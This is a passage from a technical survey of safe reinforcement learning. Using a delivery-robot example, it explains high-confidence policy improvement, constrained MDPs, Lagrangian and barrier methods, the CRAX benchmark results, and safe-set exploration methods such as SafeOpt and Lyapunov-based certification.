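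The safety case for much of this work is weaker because the methods were tuned by running trained policies in the environment. Ma and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty this way, and Rigter and colleagues did the same for 1R2R. This is harmless in a simulator, but a company with only a log and a real robot cannot do it safely. If the company compared ten settings over 100 trips each and all ten led to the risky route, it should expect 50 crashes.

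### Testing a new policy before using it

An operator with a working policy needs evidence that a new one is better before switching. Methods for safe policy improvement aim to provide that evidence from data collected with the old policy. The best-known test comes from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The test splits this data in two, using one part to find a promising policy and the other to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's mean return. If the bound does not exceed the old policy's return, the operator keeps the old policy. The split is needed because using the same episodes to choose a policy and to evaluate it would overestimate its return.

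The log shows the results of the old policy. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each return by the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If the old policy takes the risky route on one trip in ten and the new one always takes it, every risky trip in the log gets a weight of 10 and every safe trip a weight of 0.

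Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives the margin. For n episodes and values in an interval of width w, the true mean is at least

average − w × √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With returns between 0 and 1, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. Weights of up to 10 widen it to 0.39.

On a scale where a crash counts as 0 and a successful risky trip as 1, the old policy has a mean of 0.917 and the new one a mean of 0.950. Even 1,000 fresh trips under the new policy would typically give a lower bound of 0.911, which is just below the old policy's mean and so too low to pass. The log would give a bound of about 0.56, and a typical log would need about 135,000 episodes for the new policy to pass. In episodes with several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for each decision, so five decisions with a ratio of 10 each give a weight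 of 100,000.

Thomas and colleagues also considered less strict tests. A t-test, which uses the observed spread and assumes the average is roughly normally distributed, reduces the margin in this example from 0.39 to about 0.15, but that assumption fails when disasters are rare. In *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) avoid importance weights by running the old and new policies for ten fresh episodes each. They switch to the new policy only if a t-test favours it. On simulated robots, with five seeds per setting, this made individual training runs more stable and mostly prevented a bad policy from replacing a good one. It would be dangerous on the delivery robot, because if all ten risky trips succeed, which happens more often than not, their returns show no spread and the risky route passes the test at any confidence level.

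The safety guarantee also covers only the mean, so with enough data the test approves a policy that crashes on one trip in twenty. An operator who cares about CVaR can test that instead. For any y, the formula y − E[(y − R)⁺]/α never exceeds the true CVaR, so the operator can fix y in advance and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average shortfall. Dividing by α = 0.1 makes the margin ten times wider. If the crash probability were 0.005, this method would need about 110,000 fresh trips to certify that the risky route has a better CVaR than the safe one. Counting crashes and using an exact bound on their rate would take only about 2,000, because that bound is tighter when crashes are rare.

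Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a rule based on a minimum count set by the operator. In any state where the log contains an action fewer times than this minimum, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

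Suppose an old policy takes one familiar road on 60 per cent of trips, another on 30 per cent and the risky route on 10 per cent. A log of 200 trips contains about 20 risky ones. If the rule requires at least 50 examples of an action before changing its probability, the new policy still takes the risky route on 10 per cent of trips, even if three of the 20 logged risky trips ended in a crash. It takes the better of the two familiar roads on the other 90 per cent. A variant of the rule lets the probability of a poorly sampled action fall but never rise, which makes more sense when the old policy may already be taking bad risks.

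For finite tasks, the basic rule guarantees with high probability that the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one, and the allowed loss shrinks as the minimum count rises. This approach can improve the parts of a policy that the data cover well long before there are enough data to justify an entirely new policy. It relies on the old policy for everything the data do not cover, so it is only as safe as that policy.

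### A few large batches

When the agent can collect more data but changes its policy only a few times, people have time to inspect each policy before release. They can run it in a simulator, compare it with the last one and run the tests above. They don't have time for these checks if the agent updates after every trip.

The drawback of learning from batches is that a bad policy stays in place until the batch ends. A batch of 1,000 episodes on the risky route means about 50 crashes before any correction. A robot that could update its policy after each episode might leave the route after its first crash, which comes on average at episode 20.

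Bandit theory, which studies repeated single choices, shows that an agent can learn well from few batches. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) analysed the case of two actions, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number. With M batches and T rounds, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)), ignoring logarithms. Regret grows as √T for an agent that updates after every round, and about log log T batches are enough to come close to that rate.

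The table shows this calculation for 10,000 trips, leaving out constants. In the standard schedule, the first batch is as large as the regret figure, and the robot splits it evenly between the two routes.

| Batches | Scale of the regret | Trips in the first batch | Expected crashes in the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 464 | 464 | 12 |
| 3 | 193 | 193 | 5 |
| 4 | 136 | 136 | 3 |
| 5 | 116 | 116 | 3 |
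| After every trip | 100 | 1 | less than 1 |

Later batches grow very quickly. With five batches, the robot has a 5 per cent chance of seeing no crash on its first 58 risky trips. If it sees none and splits the second batch evenly too, it makes about 570 more risky trips and crashes about 28 times before anyone reconsiders the split.

An operator who wants to limit crashes needs more than the three to five batches that are enough for low regret. After n clean trips, the 95 per cent upper bound on the robot's crash rate is about 3/(n + 1). To keep the expected number of crashes in the next batch at or below one, even at that rate, the batch can have at most (n + 1)/3 risky trips. Under this limit, going from ten clean trips to 1,000 takes about 16 batches.

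Tasks with many steps need more batches because an agent may have to learn how to reach a state before it can learn what to do there. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* that about H + log log K batches are enough for near-optimal regret over K episodes of H steps, and that the dependence on H is unavoidable up to a logarithmic factor.

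### Questions between batches

The pause between batches also gives people time to answer questions about the reward, which so far has been taken as correct. Suppose a third route crosses a lawn. Its reward is 2, but the designer never considered lawns, and the true penalty for driving on one could be anything from 0 to 10. More trips would not reveal the penalty, because the robot's reward signal doesn't include one for lawns. A robot that plans for the worst case values the route at 2 − 10 = −8 and takes the safe one. If the robot asks, and the designer says that the lawn belongs to the company and nobody minds, it can start using the shortcut without having made a risky trip to find out.

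*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) builds on two earlier methods. Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, and its active version queries the designer to narrow the possibilities. Liampas's agent keeps a probability distribution over the true reward and updates it as batches of new environments arrive, while following a risk-averse policy based on that distribution. This is meant to let the agent keep learning about the reward after its original training, when it encounters things the designer did not foresee. The test environment was a 12-by-12 grid, so the approach has not yet been shown to work where the possible rewards are harder to list.

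The choice of questions matters because people can answer only a limited number. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) let a robot that learns from demonstrations ask for help in the states where its policy could be most wrong. The answers correct errors about what people value, but they don't reveal the chance of a crash unless the person happens to know it.

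### Staying close to a baseline

Some operators will accept exploration only if total reward never falls far below what their existing policy, the baseline, would have produced. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) requires the total expected reward at every point in learning to be at least a fraction 1 − η of the baseline's. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate and checks whether the condition would still hold if that action turned out as badly as its lower confidence bound allows. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action, which leaves more room for later exploration.

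With the safe route as the baseline, η = 0.05, and the scale on which a crash counts as 0, a robot that knows nothing about the risky route must make 19 safe trips before its first risky one. At that pace it crashes about once in 400 trips, like the ε-greedy robot. As the data accumulate, the lower bound rises and the robot explores more often. After roughly 220 risky trips and about 11 crashes, the bound is usually high enough for the robot to take the risky route every time.

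How much risk the fraction allows depends on where the reward scale has its zero. On the original scale, where the safe route earns a reward of 1 and a crash −20, the same 5 per cent requires 419 safe trips before the first risky one. An operator can avoid this dependence by stating the allowance as an absolute amount, such as the loss from one crash per 400 trips.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to tasks with many steps, where the agent has to judge a whole policy because a harmless first action can lead to a bad outcome later. In tasks divided into episodes, the agent decides at the start of each one whether it can follow the optimistic policy and still meet the requirement, or should follow the baseline. In both settings the requirement adds a term to the regret that grows much more slowly than √T,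 so in the long run the agent learns almost as fast as an unrestricted one.

The guarantee applies to the running total, so the agent can use up the margin it has built up all at once. After 1,900 safe trips, the robot could make 100 risky trips in a row, with about five crashes, and still meet the 5 per cent condition. The total is also an expected reward, so rewards from successful trips can offset crashes. An operator who would not accept that trade-off has to count and limit crashes separately.

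## Keeping harm within a budget during training

Setting a budget d for the expected cost per episode limits crashes separately, as in the last risk measure compared earlier. Researchers call a task with such a budget a constrained Markov decision process. The cost might be 1 for every crash, or 1 for every second above a speed limit. A task can have several costs, with a budget for each.

With a budget of 0.02 crashes per trip, the robot's best policy was to take the risky route on a random 40 per cent of trips. Always taking the risky route would exceed the budget, and always taking the safe one would do worse than the mix because it leaves the budget unused. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the best policy in such a problem may have to be random and that the usual Bellman equation may fail. The best action in one state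 depends on how much of the budget the agent uses in the others. For a small task with known probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy. Most practical methods instead subtract a weighted penalty for harm from the reward.

### A price on crashes

The price is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where R is the return and C the cost of an episode, and it adjusts λ as it learns:

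1. It improves its policy for the current λ, treating reward minus λ times cost as an ordinary reward.
2. It runs the policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost.
3. It replaces λ with λ + s × (average cost − d), where s is a step size, or with zero if the result is negative.
4. It goes back to the first step.

With a penalty of λ per crash, the risky route is worth 1.85 − 0.05λ to the robot, which is more than the safe route's 1 until λ reaches 17. Suppose the robot already knows both routes and always takes the better one at the current λ. Let λ start at 0, with step size s = 10 and batches of 100 trips. Each risky batch exceeds the budget by about 0.03 crashes per trip and raises λ by 0.3, so the robot runs 57 risky batches before λ passes 17. By then it has crashed about 285 times, while the budget allowed 114 crashes.

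Although the robot in this example has nothing left to learn about the routes, it goes over budget because λ, the penalty on harm, starts too low and rises only when harm exceeds the budget. Starting at λ = 20 would have kept the robot on the safe route for the first 15 batches, but a designer rarely knows the right value in advance.

Neural networks add a second problem because their policies change gradually. The penalty for each unit of harm keeps rising while the policy adjusts, and harm then falls well below the budget. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering, in which the penalty depends on the current excess over the budget and its trend, as well as on the accumulated excess.

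### Overspending that cancels out

Once the crash penalty reaches 17, the robot alternates between the risky and safe routes. A risky batch raises the penalty by 0.3 and a safe one lowers it by 0.2, so the robot spends 40 per cent of its batches on the risky route. That is the right average, but no single batch follows the right policy. The crash rate is 0.05 in risky batches and 0 in safe ones.

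Whether this counts as a violation depends on the measure. Suppose the budget is 25 and four successive episodes have costs of 45, 5, 45 and 5. The signed violation sums the differences from the budget, so it is 20 − 20 + 20 − 20 = 0. The one-sided violation sums only the excesses, so it is 20 + 20 = 40. Many papers call the first weak and the second strong. In the theorems, an episode's cost is the expected cost of the policy used in it, so a low cost due to luck doesn't reduce the violation. The switching robot's signed violation stops growing, while its one-sided violation grows by 0.012 per trip for as long as it runs. The one-sided measure is the better one for safety during training, because a cautious episode does not undo the damage from a reckless one.

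Efroni and colleagues analysed both measures. Their linear-programming methods, which replan before every episode, keep the one-sided violation over K episodes to the order of √K. For their Lagrangian methods, which need much less computation, they could bound only the signed violation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difference to the switching, which keeps individual policies from settling within the budget.

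*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the first one-sided bound, in which safe episodes don't cancel out violations, for an efficient method that updates the policy and the penalty weight together. The method damps the swings by rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random and by pulling the penalty weight towards zero. Near the weight at which the two routes score equally, the robot would then mix them instead of jumping between them. The bound is weak, growing as K^0.93 over K episodes. But in a simulated task with five states, the damped method settled within the constraint while the standard one kept breaking it. Changing the step size affected how fast the standard method swung, but not how far.

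*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) lowered the bound to √K. Its algorithm uses a penalty that is zero when an optimistic estimate of the policy's harm is within the budget, and otherwise takes a single high value, large enough to outweigh any reward gained by exceeding the budget. The algorithm must know the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the budget to set this high value.

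Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the budget early in training and relax it as data accumulate. The total one-sided violation then barely grows with the number of episodes, K, but the bound on lost reward rises to K^(5/6).

If a one-sided bound limits the total violation to V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. Over K = 1 million episodes, ignoring constants, a bound of √K allows at most about 33,000 episodes with an expected cost at least 0.03 above the budget. A bound of K^0.93 gives a figure above one million, so it doesn't limit the number of such episodes.

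### Trust regions, penalties and barriers

Trust-region methods limit how much the policy can change in one update, because data from the current policy are most reliable for predicting the harm from similar policies. Constrained Policy Optimization, the best-known of these methods, also recalculates the penalty weight at each update, so past violations do not accumulate in it. Suppose the robot starts on the safe route and can raise its share of risky trips by 10 percentage points per batch. It would move to 10, 20, 30 and then 40 per cent, and stop there if its estimate of harm were exact. But a batch of 100 trips at that share contains about 40 risky ones, and there is a 0.13 probability that none of them crashes. In that case, the robot would estimate that the risky route causes no harm and move on to 50 per cent.

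A penalty method subtracts κ times any excess over the harm budget, and nothing when there is no excess. This makes the best policy easier to maintain, because any κ above 17 leads the robot to make exactly 40 per cent of its trips risky ones, whereas a Lagrange multiplier above 17 leads it to make none. But κ still has to grow large enough. If it starts at 0.01 and rises by 10 per cent after each violation, it needs 79 increases to pass 17, and the robot exceeds the budget throughout that period.

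A log-barrier method maximises E[R] + b × log(d − E[C]), where b sets the strength of the barrier. As the expected cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back. With b = 0.1, the robot takes the risky route on 28 per cent of trips, and with b = 0.01 on 39 per cent. Because the policy approaches the limit from the inside, it never uses the whole budget and loses some reward. The method has to start from a policy strictly within the budget, since the logarithm is undefined otherwise, and each update must be small enough not to cross the limit.

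### What a safe starting policy buys

Without further assumptions, no learner can avoid every violation. As Müller and colleagues explain, an agent that knows neither the costs nor the transitions cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. Avoiding every violation becomes possible if the agent starts with a policy known to be strictly within the budget.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the agent knows a policy whose expected cost c₀ is below the budget d. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It follows the known policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is below (d + c₀)/2. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost fits the budget. With probability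 at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses is within the budget, and its regret over K episodes grows as √K/(d − c₀), so halving the gap between the known policy's cost and the budget doubles the regret bound.

The guarantee can delay exploration for a very long time. With a budget of 0.02, δ = 0.05 and a million trips planned, the robot would make about 811,000 safe trips before the algorithm's formula allowed a risky one. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, also found that OptPess-LP stayed on the known policy for long stretches when they implemented it. Their algorithm also uses optimistic estimates of where actions lead, which encourages exploration. It keeps the guarantee of zero violation, lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S for S states, and performed much better in their simulations.

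A simpler way to use the known policy is to mix it with an untested one. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a rule that follows the known policy with probability (w − d)/(w − c₀), where w is an upper bound on the untested policy's cost. Before its first risky trip, the robot must assume that w is 1. With a budget of 0.02 it can take the risky route on 2 per cent of trips, since even a certain crash on each of them would fit. After 100 risky trips with five crashes, its 95 per cent bound is about 0.10, and it can raise the share to 20 per cent. (A guarantee that covers the whole of training needs a somewhat wider bound.)

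If the operator knew only a policy with a cost of up to 0.019, the robot could start with one risky trip in about 980. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm first searches, within the budget, for a policy with a larger margin, and then explores from that one. In this example, the safe route has a margin of 0.02, against 0.001 for the known policy. For a million trips, the regret bound falls from about 1,000,000, which is no limit, to about 100,000, ignoring constants. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the bound's dependence on the margin, apart from logarithmic factors.

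| Method | Known safe policy needed | Violation bounded | Growth of violation | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, Efroni and colleagues | no | one-sided | √K | √K |
| Lagrangian, Efroni and colleagues | no | signed | √K | √K |
| Damped Lagrangian, Müller and colleagues | no | one-sided | K^0.93 | K^0.93 |
| Two-valued price, Stradi and colleagues | no | one-sided | √K | √K |
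| Shrinking margin, Zuo and colleagues | no | one-sided | nearly constant | K^(5/6) |
| OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues | yes | one-sided | zero | √K/(d − c₀) |
| DOPE, Bura and colleagues | yes | one-sided | zero | √K/(d − c₀) |

A robot can crash during training without violating its budget. If it stays exactly on a budget of 0.02 crashes per trip, it crashes about 20,000 times in a million trips. All of these theorems also assume a task with finitely many states and transition probabilities that never change.

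### Feasible throughout, from human judgements

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) extended the log-barrier approach to agents that receive no numerical reward or cost. Instead, people judge whether a response is harmless enough, and which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless. The agent must maximise helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness above a threshold.

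At each iteration, the algorithm uses the absolute judgements to estimate a cautious lower bound on the margin to each threshold. To find which changes help, it perturbs the policy in many random directions and asks people to compare the responses with those of the unperturbed policy. It then picks a step small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half. With high probability, every policy it runs meets every threshold, including the perturbed ones it uses only to gather comparisons. Earlier guarantees for log-barrier methods covered only the main sequence of policies.

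The proof depends on several assumptions. The designer must know a starting policy that meets every threshold with room to spare, and constants that limit how sharply the policy's behaviour can change. People's answers must depend on the underlying quality of the responses in a known, smooth way. The system must be able to generate both responses in a pair from the same random numbers. Wherever the policy is close to some of the thresholds, some change to it must move it away from all of those thresholds at once, at no less than a fixed rate. The assumption about people's answers seems the hardest to defend in practice, because an error there biases the margins that the whole method relies on.

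The guarantee also weakens quickly as constraints are added. Even in the best case, the guaranteed minimum margin falls from 0.083b with one constraint to 0.0000095b with three. The algorithm has to estimate the margins precisely enough to stay above that minimum. The number of judgements needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many judgements.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training only an adapter with eight parameters. A reward model and a cost model stood in for the human judges. Over three runs, no policy broke the threshold, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A method that adjusts a penalty for harm reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its policies broke the threshold. Going by the reported settings, a full run of 300 iterations used about 157 million simulated judgements, far more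 than any panel of people could supply. The experiment supports the theorem but does not show that the method is practical with human judges.

### Reward and cost on the CRAX benchmark

Most of the methods people use with large neural networks lack such guarantees, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental. Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, set the pattern for later benchmarks by scoring reward and cost separately. CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues published in June 2026, follows that design but runs on graphics processors, at up to 180 times the peak speed of Safety Gym's successor.

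It has eight tasks at three difficulty levels, for 24 settings in total. In three tasks, a robot moves among hazards to reach goals, circle a point or push a block. In four others, a walking robot has to obey a speed limit, stay under a low ceiling, step around hazards or keep some of its legs off the ground. In the last, a robot arm reaches for a target. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe RL methods and PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, for 500 million steps with ten seeds in each setting. As before, a method counts as safe if its final cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins the setting.

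| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe settings | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPO-Cost | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a price | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | adjusts a price using the current excess and its trend | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
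| FOCOPS | limits the size of updates | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | improves reward or reduces cost, depending on the current cost | 58% | 3 |

The misses behind the gap between 96 and 71 per cent were small. P3O exceeded the budget in seven settings, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it once, with a cost of 25.3. An operator could probably remove most such misses by training with a slightly lower budget. The difference in reward is harder to remove. At the second level of the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, leaving most of its budget unused, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

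Counts of safe settings and wins can both be misleading. At the hardest level of the leg-lifting task, PPO-Lagrangian counts as safe with a reward of 0.0 and P3O wins with 0.1, while PPO, which ignores the constraint, gets 15.6. At the easiest level of two tasks, even PPO stays within the budget, so those settings hardly test safety.

The ranking also depends on tuning. On the block-pushing task, lowering one ordinary PPO setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, well above what FOCOPS earned in the same sweep, and the method stayed within the budget. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, such settings affected safety much less than reward.

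PPO-Lagrangian adapted to training budgets of 15, 25 and 35, but lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward far more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. When agents learned from camera images, they earned less reward and exceeded the budget more often. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training for four of the methods at the easiest level. They averaged the excess over the budget across the whole run, without letting periods under the budget offset periods over it. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest excess on every task where any method exceeded the budget, except the circling task. On the speed-limit task, its average excess was larger than the budget itself. All the methods except FOCOPS exceeded the budget on that task during training but met it at the end,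 and FOCOPS barely learned to walk there. PPO-PID exceeded the budget by less than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either did, as its designers intended. P3O's early violations could rule it out for training on a physical robot, despite its rewards.

### Rare disasters within an average budget

A common objection to limiting expected cost is that it still allows rare disasters. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 2,500 in the other 1% exactly meets a budget of 25. Scoring violations one-sidedly does not help, because the measure compares expected cost with the budget, and this policy's expected cost is 25 in every episode.

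One response is to constrain the tail of the cost, as ORAC does. The worst tenth of this policy's episodes have an average cost of 250, so the policy would fail a limit of 25 on that average. Such a limit reduces reward and requires more data. If the robot had to average no more than 0.02 crashes over its worst tenth of trips, it could take the risky route on only 4 per cent of trips, and its mean return would fall from 1.34 to 1.03. A limit on the probability of a disaster has similar drawbacks. An operator needs about 3,000 episodes without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that disasters happen in fewer than one episode in 1,000.

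A stricter rule requires every episode to stay within the budget. PPO-Sauté pursues this goal by penalising the agent once its budget runs out, but its results show how difficult it is to balance cost against reward. On CRAX's goal task, one setting of PPO-Sauté's budget discount gave a cost of 99.8, about the same as ignoring the constraint. Another setting gave a cost of 0.2 but a reward of −0.6, while other methods earned about 34 and stayed within or very close to the budget.

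The designer can also limit the risk of each action. If no action may have a crash probability above 0.02, the robot can never take the risky route, so it loses the entire gain of 0.34 per trip that the average budget allowed. The robot also has to know whether an action meets the limit before taking it.

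## Staying inside what is known to be safe

Before an agent has tried an action, it can judge the danger only from measurements made elsewhere. Safe-set methods therefore keep the agent within a set of states certified as safe from its data, and enlarge that set as it learns. They aim to avoid all safety violations during training with probability at least 1 − δ, whereas a limit on average harm allows some.

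Such a method can't help with the choice between the safe and the risky route, because there is no intermediate route to try and no warning before a crash. Suppose instead that the delivery robot is exploring a lane that runs downhill and gets steadily steeper. At any point it can measure its wheels' spare grip, and it slides if that value falls below 0. The spare grip changes gradually along the lane and falls before any damage happens.

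### Growing the safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt for repeated single choices, where the agent can try any certified option at any time. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended it to agents that have to travel from state to state. Their version, SafeMDP, works as follows:

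1. The agent starts in a set of states that the designer knows to be safe.
2. From noisy measurements, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the safety value of each state. It usually does this with a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to smooth functions. It keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the safe set never shrinks.
3. It certifies a new state s if some state s′ in the set satisfies l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h. Here l is the lower bound, h is the safety threshold, and L is the most that the safety value can change per metre.
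4. It adds a certified state to the set only if it can get there in one step and can return to the old set through certified states.
5. It looks for expanders, which are states in the set where a good enough measurement would certify something new.
6. It travels by a safe path to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, takes a measurement and repeats the process. It stops when all these gaps are small.

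In the lane, let the threshold be 0 and L be 1 per metre. The robot measures a spare grip of 3 at its starting point, with an error of up to 0.5, so its lower bound is 2.5 and it certifies everything within 2.5 metres. Suppose the true value falls by 0.5 per metre and reaches 0 at 6 metres. If each estimate matches the true value, the robot's lower bound at 2.5 metres is 1.25, which certifies the lane up to 3.75 metres. The next two measurements extend this to 4.38 and 4.69 metres, and later ones bring it closer to 5 metres but never past it. The metre from 5 to 6 is safe, but the robot cannot prove it with an error of 0.5. If repeated measurements reduce the error to 0.1, the limit moves to 5.8 metres.

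The choice of L affects both speed and safety. With L = 1, the robot gets within 10 centimetres of its limit after six measurements, while with L = 2 it needs 14. With L = 0.4, which is below the true slope of 0.5, the first measurement certifies the lane up to 6.25 metres, and the robot can slide. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most earlier methods for adding a critical setting like L and for requiring the designer to divide a continuous space into discrete points.

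Some such assumption is unavoidable, however. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a safe set already as large as the agent's model allows can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside. That requires some continuity in the environment. The set stops growing when its data no longer rule out anything beyond it. If the lane became safe again after 8 metres, a robot that started at the top would probably never find out.

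SafeOpt uses the reward as its measure of safety, so an unsafe choice is one with a low reward. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) separates safety from reward, allows several safety limits at once, and uses the method to tune a quadrotor's controller. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode setting is often painful. In both tests, a standard optimistic method soon picked unsafe options, while SafeOpt did so only very rarely.

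### The proof and its price

The safety proof is a short induction, which Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, write out for their own variant. Suppose that the true safety value g lies within the bounds at every state and every step. The designer makes the bounds wide enough for this to happen with probability at least 1 − δ. The starting states are safe by assumption. If every state in the set is safe so far, and the algorithm adds s because of its neighbour s′, then

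g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the smoothness assumption, the second holds because l is a valid lower bound, and the third is the rule for adding states. So s is safe too, as is every state the algorithm adds. The only risk of failure is that the bounds are wrong, and this risk does not grow as the agent moves.

Bounds that hold everywhere at once have to be very wide. In the theorems for SafeOpt and SafeMDP they lie √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, with

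β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where B limits the complexity of the safety function and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about it. For t = 100, δ = 0.05 and a γ of just 1, the margin is at least 363 standard deviations. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 in their experiments, which by the same formula gives a margin of 1.4 standard deviations. As they explain, this aims at safety in each step, not in all steps together. A state that only just passes such a test is unsafe with probability 0.08. An agent that entered 20 such states, with independent errors, would have an 81 per cent chance of at least one violation.

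### A way back

A state that is safe to enter can still trap the robot. On a steep part of the lane, for example, the robot may have enough grip to stand still but too little to climb back up.

Much of exploration theory avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that real machines rarely satisfy this assumption, since a crashed helicopter does not take off again. They replace it with a condition on the exploring policy. If someone stops the exploration at a random moment, some return policy must be able to bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability, averaged over what the agent believes about its environment. (They call this probability δ, so their δ should be close to 1.)

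A single return policy has to work in every plausible environment. Suppose two roads lead home from the bottom of the lane, one of them has a collapsed bridge, and the robot does not know which. The robot has no safe plan, even though one road is safe, because it cannot tell which road that is. Planning with an average of the plausible environments is also a mistake. Suppose the robot's uphill start either always works on this surface or never does, with equal odds. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so ten attempts bring the robot home with probability 0.999. The true probability is 0.5, however many times it tries.

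Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a policy meeting their condition exists is NP-hard, so the computation can become infeasible as the task grows. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that is easy to compute. In the example of the uphill start, the stricter condition puts the robot's chance of returning at zero instead of 0.5, so keeping the robot safe this way rules out some exploration.

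SafeMDP avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and has to learn only which places are safe. The agent can then check for a way back by searching for connected safe states. Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a map of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a simulated rover that could climb at most 30 degrees. The full algorithm explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe action. A version that ignored expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The comparison shows what each condition contributes, but it uses a single map, and the experimenters had to tune the model to get both safety and good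 coverage, which would not be possible for a rover on an unknown planet.

### Machines with momentum

A car at speed cannot stop instantly at the edge of its safe set, so whether a state is safe depends on what the policy can do from there. Control engineers handle this with a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a height that is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. If the policy reduces the height at every step from every state below some level c, a system that starts below c stays below it and eventually settles at the target. The states below c then belong to the policy's region of attraction.

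*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets an agent enlarge the region known to be safe as it learns. Suppose that a car is x metres from the middle of its lane, and its model predicts that its policy will reduce this distance to 0.8x in one step. The prediction can be wrong by up to 0.1x² metres, which is small near the middle, where the car has data, and larger further out. The new distance is then at most 0.8x + 0.1x², which is less than x if the car starts less than 2 metres from the middle. The certified region therefore extends 2 metres on each side, and would extend 4 metres if more data halved the error.

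To collect that data, the agent may take any action that keeps the system inside the region even if the prediction is as wrong as its error bound allows. The current policy serves as the backup and brings the system back. The designer must supply a Lyapunov function, an initial policy that works near the target, and smoothness constants for both the system and the policy. The theory also assumes that the system is deterministic.

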